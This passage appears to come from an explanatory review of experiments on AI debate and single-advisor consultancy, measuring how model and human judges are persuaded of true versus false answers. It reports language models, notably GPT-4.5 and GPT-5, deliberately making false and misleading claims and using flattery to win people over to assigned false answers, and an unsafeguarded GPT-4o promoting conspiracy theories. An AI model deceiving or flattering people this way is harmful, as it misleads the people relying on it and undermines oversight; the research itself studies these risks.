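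Suppose a judge is wrong on 3 questions out of 10, for an override rate of 30%. If its confidence is 0.4 when wrong and 0.8 when right, the weighted rate is 1.2 / 6.8, or about 18%. If those confidences are reversed, the rate is 2.4 / 5.2, or about 46%. But a judge with the same confidence in every verdict scores 30% whether that confidence is 0.9 or 0.5. The measure therefore shows whether a judge is more confident when wrong than when right, but gives little information about its absolute confidence when wrong.

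For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when answers had to be 90 to 120 words long. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers leave out details the judge needs, while longer ones leave more room for emotional appeals. Beyond 120 words, the rate rose again for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B, though Phi-4 remained confident when it was wrong. Most of the models had higher rates on TruthfulQA's ordinary questions than on its adversarial ones, even though the adversarial ones are meant to trip models up. Some of the categories with the highest rates contained few questions, so those results are uncertain.

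These rates can't measure persuasive skill, because the forceful debater always had the false answer. Its log-odds of winning were therefore the value of its style minus the advantages of truth (*T*) and the judge's prior (*P*). An override rate of 30% puts that total at −147 Elo points. The forceful style could be adding 100 points while truth and the prior are together worth 247, or it could be losing the debater 50 points while they are worth 97.

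Swapping the answers would settle this. If a forceful defence of the truth then beat a neutral defence of the falsehood 90% of the time, its lead would be 382 points. The forceful style would then be worth (382 − 147) / 2, or about 117 points, and truth and prior together about 264. Even then, the rates wouldn't fairly rank the five models as persuaders, because each model was also its own judge. A high rate could mean that the model argues well or that it is easily fooled. Some of the errors may not involve persuasion, since small models often get TruthfulQA questions wrong when they answer alone.

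### Talking a model out of a correct answer

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, October 2026) dealt with this last problem by screening the questions. Ni tested Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-27B on four-option multiple-choice exam questions and kept 300 that the model had answered correctly in all seven trial runs. Ni then added to the prompt a note recommending the wrong option that the model was most likely to choose. Some notes only named the option, while others added a false argument that Claude Opus 5.5 had written to be as persuasive as possible.

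Without a note, the model got about 1% of these questions wrong. With a note and a false argument placed before the question, it got 67% wrong. When the same text came after the answer options, it got 40% wrong. A note with no argument instead did the most harm after the options, where the error rate was 22%. Attributing the note to a professor or the session's organiser rather than another participant raised the error rate by about 10 percentage points without an argument and 25 with one. Confident wording raised it by 16 points without an argument and 27 with one, compared with hedged wording.

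The model almost always answered these questions correctly on its own, so nearly every error was due to persuasion. But every note recommended a wrong answer, so this part of the study can't show whether true advice works better than false advice. Ni tested both true and false advice, this time from another participant, on 100 other questions that the model had answered correctly in only three to five of the seven trial runs.

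| Advice | Gave up a correct first answer | Corrected a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 21.4% |
| Names an option | 27.6% | 80.2% |
| Names an option and argues for it | 40.2% | 95.0% |
| Names an option, with the model's first reasoning in view | 1.9% | 23.3% |
| Names an option and argues for it, with the model's first reasoning in view | 20.5% | 71.4% |

True advice was much more effective, but this difference doesn't cleanly measure the advantage of being right. On many of these questions, the model already leaned towards the correct answer even though its first answer was wrong. Without any advice, it corrected 21.4% of its wrong answers on a second attempt and abandoned only 5.2% of its right ones. One answer is therefore a rough guide to a judge's prior, and asking several times would give a better estimate.

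When a judge rejects the official answer, the error may be in the answer key. Ni had another model check 827 of the exam questions, and it disputed 11.2% of the official answers. Excluding those questions didn't change the direction of the main results. Michael and colleagues had a similar concern about QuALITY, and estimated from their debaters' ratings of the official answers that even an ideal judge might agree with the key only about 92.5% of the time.

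The last two rows of the table matter for measuring priors. When the prompt included the model's first answer and reasoning, advice had much less effect, whether true or false. False advice moved the model about as little when the prompt attributed the same text to another participant, so the protection doesn't seem to depend on the model recognizing its own work. A model judge may therefore be harder to persuade if its first reply stays in the conversation, so it is better to ask for its opinion in a separate one, as with debaters.

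These numbers may not apply equally to other models. Ni cites another 2026 experiment in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of this model's correct answers but fewer than 1% of the correct answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

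## People persuaded of true and false answers by assigned advisors

False advice can make a language model give up an answer that it normally gets right, and it can do the same to people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026) reports four experiments in which an advisor was assigned to argue for either the true or the false answer to a reasoning question. The advisor had no opponent, so this was a form of consultancy. Being right helped the advisor in some conversations but not others, depending largely on how confident people had been in their own answers.

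### Thirty questions and five conversations

The researchers wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. The level goes down, but only 19% of people in a trial run got this right. Average accuracy over all 30 questions was 47%, no better than guessing.

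Participants first answered every question and rated their confidence from 0% (a pure guess) to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Its instructions allowed it to lie, forbade it to change sides and limited its messages to 300 characters. Participants knew that the advisor might be wrong, but not that it had an assigned answer.

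| Experiment | Advisor | Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | Average confidence on the last question | Advisor's last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 21% | True or false |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 23% | True or false |
| 3 | GPT-4.5, or a one-line hint | Half of them | 95% | Always false |
| 4 | GPT-5 or another participant | Yes | 90% | True or false |

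The main measure, persuader success, is the share of conversations after which the participant chose the advisor's answer. The other measure, confidence change, is half the participant's movement toward the advisor's answer on a scale from −100 (certain of the other answer) to +100 (certain of the advisor's). Someone who starts 40% confident in the other answer and ends 80% confident in the advisor's has moved from −40 to +80, a confidence change of 60 points.

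Some people would switch answers without being persuaded, especially if they had only guessed. The researchers estimated the chance of this as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's initial confidence as a fraction. The estimate is about 40% for someone who was 21% confident and 2.5% for someone who was 95% confident.

Most of the analysis covers only conversations in which the participant started with the answer the advisor was not assigned. Advisors with the true answer therefore spoke to people who were wrong, and advisors with the false answer spoke to people who were right. Because the participant's initial view opposed the advisor in both cases, a prior lean towards the correct answer couldn't by itself produce a truth advantage. But participants who were right may have had better reasons for their answer than participants who were wrong and reported the same confidence.

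### Separating truth from track record

The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. A helpful advisor argued for the true answer in all four, a mixed advisor in two and an unhelpful advisor in none. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often it persuaded the participant.

| | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
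|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | | 21% |
| Experiment 3, without feedback | 38% | | 48% |

People learned to distrust a bad advisor only if they found out the correct answers. Without that feedback, four wrong answers did not measurably reduce their trust. Even with feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of the participants in Experiment 1, who were unsure of their last answer. In a survey after the last conversation, participants rated this advisor's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

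Because of this track-record effect, the middle conversations can't be used to measure truth advantage when participants get feedback. By the fourth conversation of Experiment 1, the helpful advisor succeeded 95% of the time and the unhelpful one 35%. The helpful advisor always had the true answer and the unhelpful one always had the false answer, so subtracting the two rates would give a truth advantage of 60 percentage points. In the first conversation, before either advisor had a record, the difference was 24 points. Most of the later gap must come from trust in the advisors that participants had gained or lost.

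Only a participant's first and last conversations avoid the problem. The advisor has no record in the first conversation. In the last one, the researchers chose the true or false side independently of the record, so helpful and unhelpful advisors were equally likely to defend a false answer. In Experiment 3, however, the last answer was always false, so only the first conversations are usable.

### Confident people resisted false answers better

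In the last conversation of Experiment 1, advisors succeeded 82% of the time with false answers and 76% with true ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.46). Experiment 2 also showed no advantage for true answers in the last conversation, but in its first conversations, advisors succeeded 88% of the time with true answers and only 54% with false ones.

The researchers then combined all the usable conversations with language models from the four experiments.

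| Conversations | Number | Average initial confidence | Success with true answers | Success with false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 290 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| Last (Experiments 1, 2 and 4) | 387 | 47% | 81% | 78% |
| Both | 677 | 65% | 81% | 71% |

The overall difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.011). If the advisor's log-odds equal skill plus a truth advantage for true answers and skill minus that advantage for false ones, as assumed for other consultancies, then the rates of 81% and 71% give a truth advantage of about 48 Elo points. The same method gave 76 points for GPT-4o's consultancies about COVID-19.

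Initial confidence explains much of the contrast between first and last conversations. The researchers chose the first questions from those participants were most confident about, while the last questions in Experiments 1 and 2 were the ones participants were least confident about. The researchers' statistical model estimates a truth advantage of about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

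| Initial confidence | Success against people who were wrong | Success against people who were right | Truth advantage in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 6 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 70 |

Greater confidence made people much harder to persuade when they were right, but made little difference when they were wrong. Of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, so this difference didn't arise because confident people were usually right.

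The researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance, and most of the low-confidence answers came from the last conversations of two experiments, so something else about those conversations might explain the result. Confidence is the more likely explanation, because the truth advantage also rose with confidence among first conversations alone (*p* = 0.028), with a weaker trend among last conversations (*p* = 0.083).

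Experiment 3 tested whether people who are confidently right are just more stubborn by showing some participants only a message claiming that an answer was correct, with no argument. In the first four rounds without feedback, these messages changed 25% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones, so people who were right were no more stubborn. In conversations, advisors succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. The truth advantage appeared only when participants could hear the case for an answer and question it. The four rounds include the middle conversations, but without feedback an advisor's record had made no clear difference to later success.

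Participants who reported more study of physics, logic or probability were more accurate in those subjects but, surprisingly, no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

The truth advantage also varied between questions. It was positive for most but reversed for a few. For example, advisors had more trouble persuading people that the repeating decimal 0.999… equals 1, which is true, than that it doesn't.

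An experiment about conspiracy theories fits the result for low confidence. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for or against the theory. Belief rose by an average of 13.7 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, which was not a significant difference in the size of the effect. However, belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of people when the model argued against the theory and in 8% when it argued for it, a difference that favoured the truth, at least if most of the theories were false.

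Costello and colleagues also found that telling the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. The equal effects therefore depended partly on the model being allowed to make false claims. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were also allowed to make false claims in the reasoning experiments, and did so in 94% of the conversations in which they defended a false answer.

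### People and GPT-5 as advisors

In Experiment 4, the advisor was either GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, or another participant. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, had earlier compared people with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a similar quiz. They paid bonuses to the most persuasive people and the most accurate quiz takers, and randomly assigned each persuader to argue for the correct answer on some questions and an incorrect answer on others. Claude was more persuasive than people in both cases. On questions of fact, they told the persuaders which answer was correct, whereas the human advisors in Experiment 4 had only their own earlier answers to rely on.

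The researchers recruited adults in the United States and randomly assigned one member of each human pair to be the advisor. Participants who found no partner within three minutes talked to GPT-5 instead. This experiment used only questions on which the participant had been confident. Advisors had either a helpful or a mixed record.

In first conversations where the participant disagreed, GPT-5 persuaded the participant 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisors. In the last conversation, GPT-5 succeeded 90% of the time after a helpful record and 55% after a mixed one. The record made little difference for human advisors, who succeeded 51% of the time after a helpful record and 45% after a mixed one.

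One possible reason is that human advisors often explained the right answer badly. When they defended a true answer, they made at least one false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One advisor correctly argued that a helium balloon moves forwards in an accelerating car, but said that helium makes the balloon "defy gravity". A participant might reasonably conclude that such an advisor was right only by luck.

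In the last conversation, both kinds of advisor persuaded people more often when the assigned answer was true. The table's two columns of Elo points are calculated from the success rates, and the accuracy figures assume equal numbers of true and false answers.

| Advisor | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | Skill *S* | Truth advantage *T* | Participants' accuracy afterwards |
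|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | −8 | 115 | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 156 | 64 | 58% |

The two skill figures also reflect how much participants trusted any advisor and how attached they were to their own answers, so only the difference between the figures is meaningful. GPT-5's was 164 points higher.

The results don't show that the truth helped human advisors more than it helped GPT-5. The truth advantage was statistically significant for humans (*p* = 0.001) and narrowly missed significance for GPT-5 (*p* = 0.060), but a direct test of the difference between them was not significant (*p* = 0.27). The difference was 51 Elo points with a standard error of about 48, so the two truth advantages could easily be equal.

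GPT-5's greater skill would also narrow the percentage-point gap between its success with true and false answers, even if the truth helped it as much as it helped people. With a truth advantage of 115, GPT-5 would have succeeded 83% of the time with true answers and 56% with false ones, a gap of 27 points compared with 32 for people. Its actual gap was 15 points, so its greater skill accounts for only about a third of the difference between GPT-5 and people.

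Participants started this round with 50% accuracy. They ended up eight points more accurate after talking to other people than after talking to GPT-5, though this difference could be due to chance. GPT-5 was better than people at explaining true answers, but it was also better at defending false ones, and participants couldn't benefit from its skill without also being harmed by it.

GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisors', and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% of theirs. Nearly all of its participants recognized it as an AI. Across all four experiments, flattery was the only tactic in a model's opening message that predicted success, even after allowing for how the participant had begun the conversation. The researchers didn't assign tactics at random, so flattery may not have caused the success.

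### Human advisors who disbelieved their assigned answer

Since the human advisors had answered the same questions beforehand, the researchers could compare people who argued for their own answer with people who argued against it. Overall, the two groups differed little, with success rates of 50% and 48% in the last conversation. But the truth advantage was much larger among advisors arguing against their own answer, who succeeded 74% of the time with true answers and 26% with false ones. Those arguing for their own answer succeeded 56% and 43% of the time, a gap that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.45).

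The researchers suggest that people find it hard, mentally or socially, to argue well for something they believe is false. That could explain the 26% but not the 74%, because the advisors in the 74% case also disbelieved what they argued, and they did better than advisors who believed it. Grouping the same four figures by the advisor's first answer suggests another explanation.

| Advisor's own first answer | Success arguing for the true answer | Success arguing for the false answer | Gap |
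|---|---|---|---|
| True | 56% | 26% | 30 points |
| False | 74% | 43% | 31 points |

Being assigned the true answer helped advisors equally in both rows. Advisors whose own first answer had been false did about 17 points better whether they were assigned the true answer or the false one. People who get a question wrong aren't likely to be better persuaders in general, so these advisors may have been discussing harder questions, on which their partners were easier to persuade of either answer.

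The figures are too uncertain to choose between these explanations. Human advisors had only 122 usable last conversations, or roughly 30 for each of the four figures, so each figure has a standard error of 8 or 9 percentage points. The paper also reports that advisors assigned true answers succeeded 57% of the time when their first answer had been wrong and 55% when it had been right, apparently over a larger set of conversations. If that set is larger, the 74% is probably too high. In a larger experiment, researchers could compare advisors with different first answers on the same question. Any remaining difference would have to come from the advisors or their partners.

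GPT-5's results can't be split in a similar way because the true answer was nearly always the one it would have given itself. Some of its truth advantage may therefore come from arguing for answers it believed. Carro and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using subjective questions.

### How concessions inflate the truth advantage

GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up its assigned answer, even though its instructions forbade changing sides. Khan and colleagues had tried to prevent such concessions through their instructions and choice of questions. In this study, the researchers kept the concessions in their main results and used GPT-5.5 to label every conversation so they could measure how much difference the concessions made.

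Language models conceded in 8.0% of the conversations in which they defended a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. They conceded more often when the participant disagreed with the false answer (11.0%) than when the participant already accepted it (2.6%). But resistance from the participant didn't prompt every concession, since about a fifth of the 119 came in the model's first message, and in 14 the model corrected a participant who had agreed with it.

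Nearly half of all concessions came from one question, which asks when a jar was half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The correct answer is day 9. Models assigned to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time, probably because the doubling rule makes that answer almost impossible to defend. Eleven of the 30 questions produced no concessions.

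Concessions also became more common over the session, rising from 0.8% of first conversations to 9.0% of fifth conversations. The model's context included all its earlier conversations with the participant, and the researchers suspect that it followed its instructions less well as the context grew.

When a participant disagreed at the start, models succeeded 71% of the time if they did not concede and 8% if they did. Since nearly all concessions happen on the false side, they lower only the false-side success rate:

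false-side success = (1 − *q*) × success without concession + *q* × success with concession

Here *q* is the share of conversations in which the model concedes. If true and false answers were equally persuasive, with 71% success on each side, an 11% concession rate would lower false-side success to 64%. That would look like a truth advantage of seven percentage points, or about 28 Elo points. The sourdough question's 54% concession rate would lower false-side success to 37%.

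The actual effect on the combined results was smaller, because only 12 of those 677 conversations contained a concession. The 677 exclude most of the later conversations, where concessions were more common. Without the 12, false-side success rises from 71% to 73%, while true-side success stays at 81%. In the researchers' statistical model, the truth advantage falls by only about a fifth, from about 48 Elo points to 37, but its *p*-value rises from 0.011 to 0.053, so it is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

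The researchers warn that the lower estimate may be too low. A model may concede because the participant understands the question well and keeps pointing out the flaw in its case. Such a person would probably have resisted a more stubborn model too, so excluding the conversation leaves out a real failure to persuade. This happens almost only when the advisor is defending the false answer. For example, if an advisor persuades 70 out of 100 people and concedes to 10 of the other 30, excluding those 10 raises its success rate to 78%. If all 10 would have resisted anyway, the correct figure is still 70%.

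The researchers therefore treat the lower estimate as a minimum. The original estimate is close to a maximum because it counts nearly every concession as a failure that would have happened anyway. Together, the two estimates suggest a truth advantage of between 37 and 48 points.

Concessions can't explain the larger effects. Only four of the 290 first conversations with a model contained a concession, far too few to produce the 22-point gap between true and false answers in those conversations. Excluding concessions also made the dependence on confidence slightly stronger. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 didn't concede in any of its 702 conversations, and its success rates still differed by 15 points.

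GPT-5 conceded less often than GPT-4.5, partly because the researchers had dropped six questions with high concession rates, including the sourdough question. But on the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it defended a false answer, so most of the change probably came from GPT-5 following its instructions better. Fewer concessions make the measurement cleaner, but they also mean that the model persists more in deceiving people. When defending false answers, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5.

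Human advisors conceded in 6.4% of their conversations, more often than the models did overall, and 41% of those concessions came in the first message. Removing them barely changed the gap between true and false answers.

Counting only explicit concessions misses advisors that never argued for their assigned answer. A second search found such failures in 3.5% of the models' conversations and 9.1% of the human advisors', and the label for concessions had caught only about a third of them. For models, these failures were also more common when the assigned answer was false (5.4%) than when it was true (1.5%). Excluding them as well did not change the models' combined truth advantage, but checking only for phrases like "you're right" could miss a larger problem in another experiment.

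### What a single advisor can't show about debate

In these conversations, only the participant could challenge the advisor. About half the participants asked for evidence or tested the advisor's reasoning, and fewer than a third openly disagreed. People who are unsure of their answer may not know what to object to, which would explain why the truth advantage disappeared at low confidence.

In a debate, the opponent can supply the objection, so the low-confidence result doesn't imply that debate fails with undecided judges. Khan and colleagues' human judges had never read the story, yet debaters with the correct answer had an advantage of about 350 Elo points with them. The opponent alone doesn't explain the difference between this result and the conversations with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, because verified quotations contributed to the debaters' advantage and no one checked the models' claims during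 the conversations. But in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which used no hidden text, people also became more accurate after debates and not after consultancies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports higher accuracy after debate with all five kinds of human and model judges that it compares.

An advisor's success also partly reflects people's willingness to take advice from anyone. In Experiment 3, where participants were on average 95% sure of a correct answer, one-line hints without feedback changed 16% to 19% of answers. In a debate, both sides benefit from this deference, so it mostly cancels out. Without an opponent, it adds to the advisor's apparent skill, and a poor track record can lower that apparent skill even when the arguments are no worse.

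*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suggests that the truth advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive, and cites Khan and colleagues' consultancies in support. In Khan and colleagues' debates, however, the truth advantage grew as the debaters became more skilled. GPT-5's smaller gap is a reason to worry about people who get advice from a single model, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if a second GPT-5 argued the other side.

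The researchers recommend trying Khan and colleagues' debate format on questions like their own. The most informative version would keep the same 30 questions, ask participants how confident they are beforehand, and then give some of them one advisor and others two opposing advisors. If an opposing advisor supplies the knowledge that unsure people lack, the truth advantage should appear at low confidence in the debates but not in the single-advisor conversations.
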